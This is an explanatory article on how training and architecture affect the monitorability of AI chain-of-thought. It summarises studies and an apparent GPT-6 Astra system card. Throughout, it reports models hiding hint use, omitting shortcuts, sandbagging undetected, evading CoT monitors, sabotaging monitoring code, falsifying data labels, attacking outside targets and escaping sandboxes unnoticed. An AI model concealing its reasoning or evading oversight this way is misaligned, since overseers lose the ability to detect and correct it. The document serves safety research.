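The end of each pass is a natural point at which to inspect a looped model, because the activations have the same form every time. *Latent reasoning interpretability* applied the logit lens to Huginn and found that a wrong answer sometimes changed to the right one from pass to pass. The author calls the findings preliminary. Ouro is easier to inspect this way because it learns to predict the next token after every pass. Zhu and colleagues argue that these predictions match the final output better than a written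 chain of thought does, and are therefore more faithful. But the predictions from Ouro's four passes usually don't show why the model settled on an answer, only when it did.

A probe can also appear to read hidden reasoning when it doesn't. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with 2.3 million weights on a task in which the input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes on the activations detected this perfectly after every pass, with an AUC of 1.0. But so did probes on the model before that training, and probes that saw only the input. Even a single number recording whether the leak was present, used as the only predictor, reached an AUC of 0.99. The probes had detected the leak in the prompt, and the model's reasoning about it added nothing to their accuracy. Without such controls, a developer could wrongly take a perfect score as evidence that a probe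 can monitor the model's reasoning.

It is unclear how well researchers will be able to interpret latent reasoning in larger models. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a 2026 study of DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that refines a whole passage at once and keeps hidden states alongside the draft. The researchers who conducted the study argue that they can often tell what those states encode. Sheffield and colleagues consider such work useful but doubt it can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect it to become less effective as models grow. Even Vegesna and Dahal, who want networks with far more layers, recommend scaling up written reasoning at the same time, at least until researchers are good at putting latent reasoning into words.

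## What happens when written reasoning gets shorter

A developer can train an existing model to write shorter reasoning, whereas moving reasoning into the activations takes a new design. Customers pay the output price for reasoning tokens, which make up most of the bill on benchmarks, so halving the length of the reasoning nearly halves the cost of using the model.

### How developers shorten the reasoning

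In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If only correctness counts, a right answer with 400 tokens of reasoning earns the same reward as one with 2,000. A *length penalty* makes the shorter one worth more. The Kimi team at Moonshot AI used a version that compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

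reward = *c* + β · (0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest))

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short. With β = 1, four answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Tokens | Length term | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 400 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
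| Correct | 1,200 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Correct | 2,000 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 800 | +0.25, not counted | 0 |

The formula penalizes every token equally, so a sentence that repeats a calculation gets the same penalty as an equally long one that discloses the model's use of a hint. If neither helps the model find the right answer, training favors dropping both, although only the disclosure is useful for monitoring the model.

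*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared Kimi's formula with two other methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every answer at a fixed number of tokens before scoring it, so answers under the limit face no pressure to get shorter. L1 adds an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to the prompt and penalises the model for going over or under that target.

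L1 in effect gives the model an *effort setting*. Many commercial models also have one, which lets customers choose low, medium or high effort without changing the weights. Two other methods also reduce costs. In *distillation*, a model learns to imitate another model's answers, including short reasoning. In *routing*, software sends easy requests to a smaller model or one that doesn't reason in writing.

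Shortening a model's written reasoning can also change behavior unrelated to length. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that distillation with L1 lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score by about 10 percentage points on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, while its multilingual performance rose by 1 to 2 points. A developer who tested the long-reasoning version would need to repeat the safety tests on the shortened one.

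### More effort, easier monitoring

OpenAI found that models tended to be easier to monitor when their chains of thought were longer, including when the same model ran at different effort settings. A cheaper setting can therefore make a model harder to monitor. At high effort, a model does more reasoning as well as writing more words, so the result doesn't mean that just any extra text helps.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first and then barely changed. The company still lists limits on reasoning length as one way training could reduce monitorability.

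A developer can recover some of what a low reasoning setting leaves out by asking the model about its answer afterwards. OpenAI kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the context and added questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped monitors most when the original reasoning was short. The model's reasoning about the follow-up question was more useful to monitors than its reply, so models apparently revealed more in their reasoning than to the user. The developer pays for the extra tokens only for cases it wants to examine. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

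### The monitorability tax

A large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI tested whether this makes large models harder to monitor. It trained a family of models whose training compute before reinforcement learning differed by up to about 100 times, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks in mathematics, science and programming. It ran each model at many effort settings and compared the models' monitorability at settings where they solved the same share of test problems.

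In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model run at low reasoning effort, and it was easier to monitor. The longer reasoning usually costs more in total, and OpenAI calls this extra cost the *monitorability tax*.

OpenAI shows the size of the tax only in a chart, so the following case uses invented token counts. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights solves a problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and one with 14 billion weights needs 8,000 tokens to do equally well. At two operations per weight and token:

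| | Large model, low effort | Small model, high effort | Large model, more effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 70 billion | 14 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens of reasoning | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Operations | 140 trillion | 224 trillion | 224 trillion |
| Capability | baseline | same | somewhat higher |

The tax is 84 trillion operations, or 60 percent. If the small model had needed only 5,000 tokens, there would have been no tax. The last column shows what else the developer could get from the same compute. OpenAI also uses "tax" for this difference in capability, which it describes as small.

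The comparison leaves out waiting time. Erdil's rule is that a dense model's speed falls with the square root of its size, so the small model would write about 2.2 times as fast as the large one. Its 8,000 tokens would take about 3.6 times as long as the large model's 1,000. That delay could matter more than the price to a programmer waiting for an answer.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so chance may have affected the results. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. On unfamiliar problems, the small model might need much more reasoning to catch up, or might not catch up.

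### What disappears from the text

If shortening a model's reasoning removes only padding, such as repeated checks and restatements, a monitor has less to read, costs less to run, and still finds everything it needs. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) supports the claim that only padding is lost. Its length penalty shortened the reasoning on easy and medium mathematics problems, and sometimes removed it, with almost no loss of accuracy. On hard problems the reasoning shrank less and accuracy improved. But a monitor may need sentences that the model can do without, and measuring accuracy doesn't show whether those sentences were removed.

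To test this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using all three methods. They then checked whether a monitor could detect outside influences on the models' answers to other questions. In one test, the model advised a user whose preferences were visible in a profile or in material such as emails and browsing history. Even with chains of thought up to 70 percent shorter, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original on a scale from 0 to 1, so the monitor mostly did not need the missing text to detect this kind of influence. The shortest chains still began by summarising the user's views, for example "Since Greg is left leaning".

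The other test showed that chains can also lose *steps* that a monitor needs. It used 150 medical exam questions with an added sentence claiming that most colleagues or most doctors favored a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with L1's smallest budget, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

One question described a teenager with a fever and rigid muscles after surgery. The right treatment was dantrolene, but the added sentence favored cyproheptadine, and Qwen3-8B chose it both before and after the training. Before training, the model gave the added sentence as its reason. After training, it argued for the drug on medical grounds without mentioning the sentence. Among answers that followed such hints, the monitor judged that the model's reasoning ignored the hint in 6 percent of cases before training and 40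 percent after. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint but presented it as confirming its own conclusion, in 37 percent of cases after training, up from 11 percent before.

A minimum length would not reliably prevent this. Olmo3-7B with the smallest L1 budget wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The loss depended more on how much the chains had shortened than on how long they were, so a developer has to compare the model with its earlier version.

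Missing steps are a particular problem for weak monitors. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can read smoothly and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. Developers who use a small, cheap model as the monitor may find shortened reasoning harder to check than tests with a strong monitor suggest.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found a mild loss in a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They penalized length only on questions where every sampled answer was correct, and only in answers longer than the median. Another model rated the chains from 0 to 4 for legibility and for *coverage*, meaning whether they contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. On hard science questions, the combined rating, √(legibility × coverage), fell 8 percent, from 3.79 to 3.48, while the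 average chain shrank by two-thirds, from 71 sentences to 24. However, a rating of completeness is weaker evidence than a detection test, because the missing sentences could be the ones that reveal misconduct.

*Compressed or odd language* is the third possible result of length pressure, but there is little evidence for it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which models got around a word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple counter may treat a whole sentence as one word. The penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, and a monitor that reads Chinese could still follow such text. Private abbreviations would be harder to monitor, because no monitor would know them in advance. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who predicted that length penalties would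 reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks.

### When the answers change too

A chain of thought can also become a worse guide to a model's behavior without losing any important text. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested how well other models could predict a model's answer to a new question after reading its reasoning on a similar one. If *a* is the share of correct predictions without the reasoning and *b* the share with it, the score is

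(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

For the original Qwen3-8B, *a* was 68.3 percent and *b* 77.8 percent. The reasoning therefore removed about 30 percent of the prediction errors. After training, the scores changed as follows:

| Model and method | Reduction in length | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Kimi's formula | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
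| Qwen3-4B, Kimi's formula | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting, mainly because the models had become less consistent, more often giving different answers to the same question. Changes in consistency correlated with changes in the score at 0.87, compared with 0.46 for changes in length.

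For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and named glucose as the deciding factor. With L1 and a budget of 1,000 tokens, it still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for patients with borderline glucose and a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose. The score on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent. An overseer who believed the stated reason would often predict the model's answers incorrectly. Some of this inconsistency could come from any further training on a narrow set of mathematics problems, even without a length penalty.

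These experiments don't cover agents on long tasks, where hidden misconduct could do the most harm. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a test with secret side tasks, but even models with 32 billion weights couldn't complete it reliably enough.

### Penalties on length and on content

A length penalty gives a model little reason to drop an admission of cheating in particular. In the example with Kimi's formula, removing a 16-token sentence about cheating raises the reward by 0.01, as does removing any other 16 tokens. If the developer instead subtracted 1 point whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating, removing the same sentence would raise the reward by 1. The model could also avoid that penalty by not cheating, but then it would lose any reward the cheating earned.

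Google accidentally applied such pressure in a small training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that works only for the known tests. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

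Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that their number rose in line with the signs, to 126. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and those it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. A monitor that read each chain could still have caught most of the shortcuts, but it would have missed about four times as many as before.

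In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout training. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. The comparable run wasn't used to train any production model.

A flawed reward can make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor, even when training doesn't penalize the reasoning itself. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found this by training pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a flawed reward that it could exploit and one with the correct reward. A developer who adds a length penalty to a flawed reward may therefore see less useful reasoning for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

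The two kinds of damage also respond differently to repair. Anwar and colleagues trained models to write reasoning that tells a reader more about the answer that follows. Apart from an adjustment for the length of the answer, the reward is

log( probability of the answer after its own chain / average probability of that answer after all chains sampled for the prompt )

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 on average, the ratio is 4 and the model earns a reward. A vague chain that would fit any answer gives a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so it earns no reward. Training also penalizes the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

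In gpt-oss-120b with shortened reasoning, the method of Anwar and colleagues recovered 56 percent of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the token savings. Rewarding longer chains was competitive there, but it did not work for a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating at first. Rewarding length made the chains more than four times as long but raised the share of cheating caught to only 3.9 percent. The method of Anwar and colleagues raised it to 37.4 percent with chains of about the same length.

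## GPT-6 Astra and the causes of falling monitorability

Researchers can change one thing at a time in experiments on small open models, but companies usually change the architecture, data and training together between releases. When a new model is harder to monitor than the last one, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was, outsiders therefore struggle to find out why.

The Information reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses looped layers, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI released the model on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents OpenAI's safety tests and compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability, but denies that architecture explains one related change, Astra's greater control over what its chain of thought contains.

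*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the debate that followed. Safety researchers said that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into unmonitorability. Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had asked developers in a 2025 position paper to measure and report monitorability. Pachocki has also said that Astra's depth of computation is less than twice that of GPT-4.

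### Monitoring under ordinary conditions

OpenAI used the evaluations by Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and did not try to influence what the models revealed. The results depended on what the monitor could read:

| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
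| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row arises because Astra writes less. At medium effort, its chains of thought are much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. This was clear in three evaluations, which covered secret side tasks, coding tasks with no honest solution, and medical questions with missing evidence. In all three, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of equal length.

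In two other evaluations, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote as much. One concerns destructive actions, and the other adds a patient's own opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra writes for each answer seem independent of the opinion. Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen3-8B after they trained it to write shorter reasoning.

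Astra's wording also makes it harder to monitor. When Astra gets around the rules of an impossible coding task, it often describes the workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly describes it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this difference as proof of deliberate concealment, but it does cause the monitor to miss more cases. UK AISI, which tested Astra before release, found that it reasons in a more compressed style than Sol and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning, though the institute could still generally follow the reasoning.

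Astra's higher score for actions only partly reflects greater openness. In two evaluations, its final answers more often mentioned the hint that had influenced them. In another, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra had hidden them less skilfully. Some of the remaining difference comes from errors by the monitor.

### Tests of concealment

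OpenAI also told the models to hide what they were doing, so these tests measure what a model can conceal, not how often it would do so without being told to.

CoT controllability is one such ability. The CoT-Control test pairs an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models with it. None followed the instruction in more than 15.4 percent of cases, which the company called good news for monitoring. Six months later, Astra followed it in most cases when its chain of thought was of moderate length. Astra could also follow an instruction to think about something other than the question. When it was asked about a historical figure, it filled its chain of thought with a description of a sunlit desk and a mug, then gave the right answer.

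| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows an instruction about its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows such an instruction in UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| CoT monitor detects deliberate wrong answers when the model is trying to evade it | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The older GPT-5.5 scored 1.7 percent on the first test. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because long ones are harder to control. Otherwise, Astra could have scored higher just by writing less.

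The last row comes from a test of sandbagging with multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. When asked to sandbag, both models lowered their share of correct answers from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. In a similar test with programming tasks, the CoT monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging when the model tried to evade the monitor. Sol didn't sandbag in that test even when asked, so the two models can't be compared there. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, even though it reads everything. A deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so a monitor depends heavily on the reasoning to tell them apart. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged in secret.

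Sabotage leaves more evidence in the actions. In one test, the models worked on a copy of OpenAI's own code and also had to carry out a hidden task, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the chain of thought. A monitor that saw the whole run and was tuned to flag anything suspicious missed almost nothing. The production system, which ranks alerts by urgency, sometimes ranked Astra's sabotage too low to alert the security team immediately. In a second test, Astra had to break out of a restricted environment, and a monitor that saw everything caught every attempt. Astra found it harder to evade the chain-of-thought monitor at higher effort, because a longer chain gave it more chances to mention the hidden task.

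In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and the CoT monitor detected every successful attack. When OpenAI added that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without telling it to hide anything, Astra wrote far less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest effort included no reasoning at all. But in the sandbagging test, merely mentioning the monitor made no clear difference.

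### Better behavior, weaker evidence

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it behaved better than Sol in most of the company's tests. The table gives the share of runs with unwanted behavior.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries to get around a second model that has blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
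| Attacks a decoy during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in office software, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first three rows are for maximum reasoning effort. The last row corresponds to 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks. OpenAI looked for this misconduct by judging the models' chains of thought, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning could get fewer flags for the same behavior. For example, if the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious cases but only 37 percent of Astra's, both models would have had about 91 cases. A difference in detection probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since attacks on the decoy and attempts to get around a barrier are visible in the model's actions.

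The other difficulty is that Astra's reasoning more often shows suspicion that a task is a test. It did so in 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check only detects suspicion that appears in the written reasoning, and Astra writes less than Sol does.

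Apollo Research found a large improvement over Sol in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model expressed awareness that it was being tested in 41 percent of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 51 percent at the highest. UK AISI gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulated network with apparent internet access. The model attacked outside targets, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When internet access was explicitly banned, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the network was simulated influenced these attacks.

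In an essay that OpenAI published on September 6, Pachocki argues that good test results may not be enough. In situations further from their training, models can fail to apply the values they learned, and people may not be able to predict when. Oversight matters most in those situations, and it is harder with a model that reveals less.

### What Astra can do without writing

UK AISI measured no-CoT capability by having models answer competition mathematics problems without writing any working. Researchers estimated how long a strong student would need for each problem. A model's *time horizon* is the length of problem, measured in student time, that it solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, almost nine times Sol's 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

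The institute estimated this measure again in the December 2026 report by Taylor and colleagues, which draws on its pre-release tests of many models. According to Ifeng Tech, a Chinese news site, the new estimates are about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for any model tested before it. The jump is a little smaller when measured against all earlier models, but it is still between six and seven times.

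OpenAI found the same in its own tests, including tasks that required an immediate number so that the model couldn't move its working into the answer or a tool call. The company has no plans to offer customers a setting that switches reasoning off. But Astra sometimes leaves its reasoning empty without being told to, so the ability also matters at normal settings.

Astra still leaves a written record when it works on harder tasks. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly during a programming job. Astra could do both, but a monitor that saw everything detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI found no sign that the model could conceal necessary reasoning inside text about something else. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that sufficiently long calculations must pass through text. However, Astra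 can solve much harder problems than Sol before it needs to write out its reasoning.

### Looping, capability or training

If Astra is looped, the extra passes let it take more steps that build on one another before it has to write. That would explain why it solves harder problems without writing out its reasoning and why its chains of thought are shorter. In the Ouro experiments, extra passes sometimes made concealment harder to detect, which gives this explanation some support.

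Looping could still explain the gap even though the gap closes when chains of equal length are compared. Suppose looping lets Astra solve a problem with 300 tokens where Sol needs 1,000. A comparison of 1,000-token chains leaves that problem out for Astra, or includes it only at a higher effort setting, and so removes the effect of looping. It would also hide a reduction caused by training or by better text prediction. The comparison therefore shows that short chains account for most of the loss of monitorability, but not why the chains are short.

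Pachocki's statement that Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4 makes an extreme design unlikely, because a model of that depth can't run dozens of passes through a full-sized stack of layers. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and monitorability fell relative to Sol, whose depth OpenAI has not published. A modest increase in depth could also matter a lot if it lets the model complete one more useful step on many problems. Nobody knows how many serial steps a language model needs to solve a 30-minute competition problem, so an almost ninefold longer horizon doesn't imply nine times the depth.

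Monitorability could also fall without a change of architecture, because a more capable model may recognise a method at once where a weaker one has to try several in writing. Raschka has suggested that better models need less scratch text, and OpenAI's findings on the monitorability tax also suggest this. OpenAI describes Astra as having both less need and less inclination to write out its reasoning. Greater capability can explain the reduced need, but it doesn't obviously explain why Astra defends answers on other grounds when a patient's opinion has influenced them.

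Training can affect inclination directly. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, for example by grading it. Indirect pressure is harder to exclude. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training can make reasoning less revealing even if the grader sees only the final output. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. The other route works through selection. Take 100 runs, half with candid reasoning and half with bland reasoning, where 60 percent of the candid ones and 90 percent of the bland ones end in an answer that looks safe:

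| Reasoning | Runs | Runs with a safe-looking answer | Share of rewarded runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid | 50 | 30 | 40% |
| Bland | 50 | 45 | 60% |

Training makes the rewarded runs more likely, and their bland reasoning becomes more common with them, even though nobody graded it. Training could therefore have a large effect even if OpenAI's assurance about direct grading is true. The paper also proposes two remedies that preserve more monitorability.

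### OpenAI's November study

On November 10, 2026, OpenAI published a study of the causes of falling monitorability, with Pachocki among its senior authors. The researchers looked at four stages or ingredients of development and used no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as their two proxies. Their main findings divide neatly between the proxies:

| Change during development | Effect |
| --- | --- |
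| A base model that predicts text better | Higher no-CoT capability |
| Some changes of architecture | Higher no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can raise CoT controllability |
| Training on data that models generated | Can raise CoT controllability |

A *base model* is the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI concludes from the combined findings that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The two proxies don't measure how candidly a model usually writes, because a model that can work silently or shape its text may still write candidly most of the time.

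The second row is consistent with what OpenAI said in September, because the statements concern different properties. In the system card, the company said that changes in controllability were "not differentially due to any architectural changes". That denial did not cover no-CoT capability, the shorter chains or the fall in monitorability as a whole. The November study attributes part of no-CoT capability to architecture and attributes controllability to reinforcement learning and data.

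Together, however, they weaken a broader claim often made in the September debate, that architecture had nothing to do with Astra's problem. Some architectural changes let models do more without writing, and Astra writes less than Sol. But this general finding doesn't show how much of Astra's own jump came from its architecture.

The two properties may also influence each other. OpenAI found that changes in controllability correlated with the rise in no-CoT capability. One possible reason is that a model can write anything once it no longer needs the text to find the answer. If so, an architecture that improves silent reasoning would also indirectly make the text easier for the model to control.

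OpenAI also observed that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, more than in earlier models. A model's architecture stays the same throughout such a run, so any rise within the run must come from training. But the architecture may decide how much the training achieves. These invented figures show the difficulty:

| CoT controllability | Before reinforcement learning | After |
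| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | 5% | 20% |
| Looped model | 5% | 60% |

The first row shows that the same training achieves only 15 points in an ordinary model, so someone who saw only the second row would be wrong to attribute all 55 points to training. OpenAI's word "differentially" suggests that it has ruled out a pattern like this one, but the system card states the conclusion without describing the experiment behind it.

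Test results from a Google model support OpenAI on this point. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on CoT-Control than every model current in October 2026, and Gemini models generally scored higher than OpenAI's. Nobody had noticed earlier because the test didn't exist when the model came out. Google has disclosed little about the model's design, but it showed high controllability well before Astra and has not figured in the dispute over looping.

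Anwar and colleagues provide independent evidence about data as well. In one experiment, they started from a model whose reasoning had become less monitorable after fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and their training method made it more monitorable again. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that nobody had deliberately degraded. These results don't prove that training reduced Astra's monitorability, because a developer might be able to train a looped model to explain its reasoning better regardless of why it was terse.

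### Better prediction, less text

The finding about base models may matter most in the long run, because every developer tries to improve text prediction. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln *p* )

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. With one in two, the perplexity is 2.

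As a model's perplexity falls, it plausibly gets better at silent reasoning. If a document contains "347 × 12 = 4,164", the author may have worked out the product on paper, but the text gives only the result. To predict that result well, the model must do the calculation inside its layers. Writers often state conclusions without showing how they derived them, and a model that predicts these conclusions better has often learned to derive them in a single forward pass.

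draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects the evidence for this link. Models built on base models with lower perplexity consistently do better without a chain of thought. The post asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. It also argues that architecture can add to the effect, and cites the reports that Astra is looped.

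The size of that addition is the most direct public evidence on what sets Astra apart. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, describes a line that predicts no-CoT capability from perplexity, fitted to models released before Astra. Astra lies about 6.6 standard deviations above that line on one benchmark, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra lies about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's own line includes Astra in the fit, which makes the model appear to follow the trend.

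Suppose four older models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four equally spaced levels of prediction quality, and a new model scores 8 at the next level. A line fitted to the four older models predicts 5 for the new one, which is 3 points below its actual score. A line fitted to all five models predicts 6.8, which reduces the gap to 1.2. The gap shrinks because an unusual model pulls the fitted line toward itself, especially when it is also the newest and lies at the end.

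If the figures hold, better text prediction alone doesn't explain Astra's silent reasoning. Looping is an obvious candidate for the rest, but different training data or reinforcement learning could also explain it. The figure of 6.6 standard deviations is less exact than it looks, because the normal variation between models is estimated from a small number of earlier ones.

The link with perplexity also appears among models that outsiders can test. According to Barlark, the researchers checked 25 open-weight models and estimated their perplexity on one alignment team's code, documents and messages. Closed models are harder to test because a customer can't always switch their reasoning off. The researchers excluded Claude models that reasoned in more than 10 percent of samples. For the remaining Claude models, they marked any answer with reasoning as wrong, which could understate what those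 models can do without written reasoning. They estimate a horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) for OpenAI's internal model and project hour-long tasks by 2027 if the trend continues.

A ban on looped layers would therefore not be enough to keep models writing their reasoning, because better prediction would keep reducing their need for text. According to the post, a pause in perplexity improvements would remove one source of silent reasoning, but changes in architecture could still increase it.

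### The trend in other companies' models

UK AISI's December results cover more than OpenAI's models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the findings, and ifeng Tech gives some of the numbers. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing the models to do it, and has no figures for how often they do it in normal use.

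In a separate experiment, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its normal safeguards switched off, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. The figure was below 15 percent for models tested earlier and 32 percent for a newer model that the institute lists only by a code name. These percentages exclude refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of them.

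Looped layers don't readily explain this result. The monitor never saw the models' reasoning, so the models must have become better at acting in ways that looked harmless or at choosing escapes that needed few steps. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Astra showed the same pattern with written reasoning, where it couldn't hide long and difficult tasks. In both cases, monitoring fails first on easier tasks, and more tasks become easy as models become more capable.

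### Separating the causes

Outsiders lack the evidence to say how much each cause contributed to Astra's fall in monitorability. OpenAI could supply much of it from models and records it already has:

| Evidence | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| The number of different layers and passes in Astra and Sol, and whether passes share a cache | How much hidden depth Astra gained |
| The same Astra weights run with fewer passes | Whether the extra passes are what it uses to reason silently |
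| Perplexity of both base models on the same texts | How much of the jump better prediction would lead one to expect |
| Saved versions from before, during and after reinforcement learning | When the reasoning became shorter and easier to control |
| A looped and an ordinary model with the same data, compute and training | The effect of looping itself |

Running the same weights with fewer passes is the cheapest experiment, but it can mislead, because a model trained to use every pass may fail when it loses some, and its failures wouldn't show how an ordinary model would reason. The matched pair in the last row avoids this problem. Both models would need to be large enough to reason well, and the researchers would have to save versions of both before reinforcement learning to tell whether looping changes what the training does. They would also need several runs of each design, since differences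 of a few points can arise by chance.

For each model, the researchers should report no-CoT capability, controllability and monitorability separately, because a looped model could get better at solving problems without a chain of thought and still be easy to monitor if it keeps writing out its reasoning candidly. They should also use a monitor other than Sol, which may read its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's.

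Outside testers would need more access to do this work than they had in September. Apollo had three days with Astra, two of them with visible reasoning. It could not see Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI didn't have time to complete its monitorability tests on agents, and it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors. It also found that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated security tasks. A customer who relies on those summaries would have even less information than the testers had.

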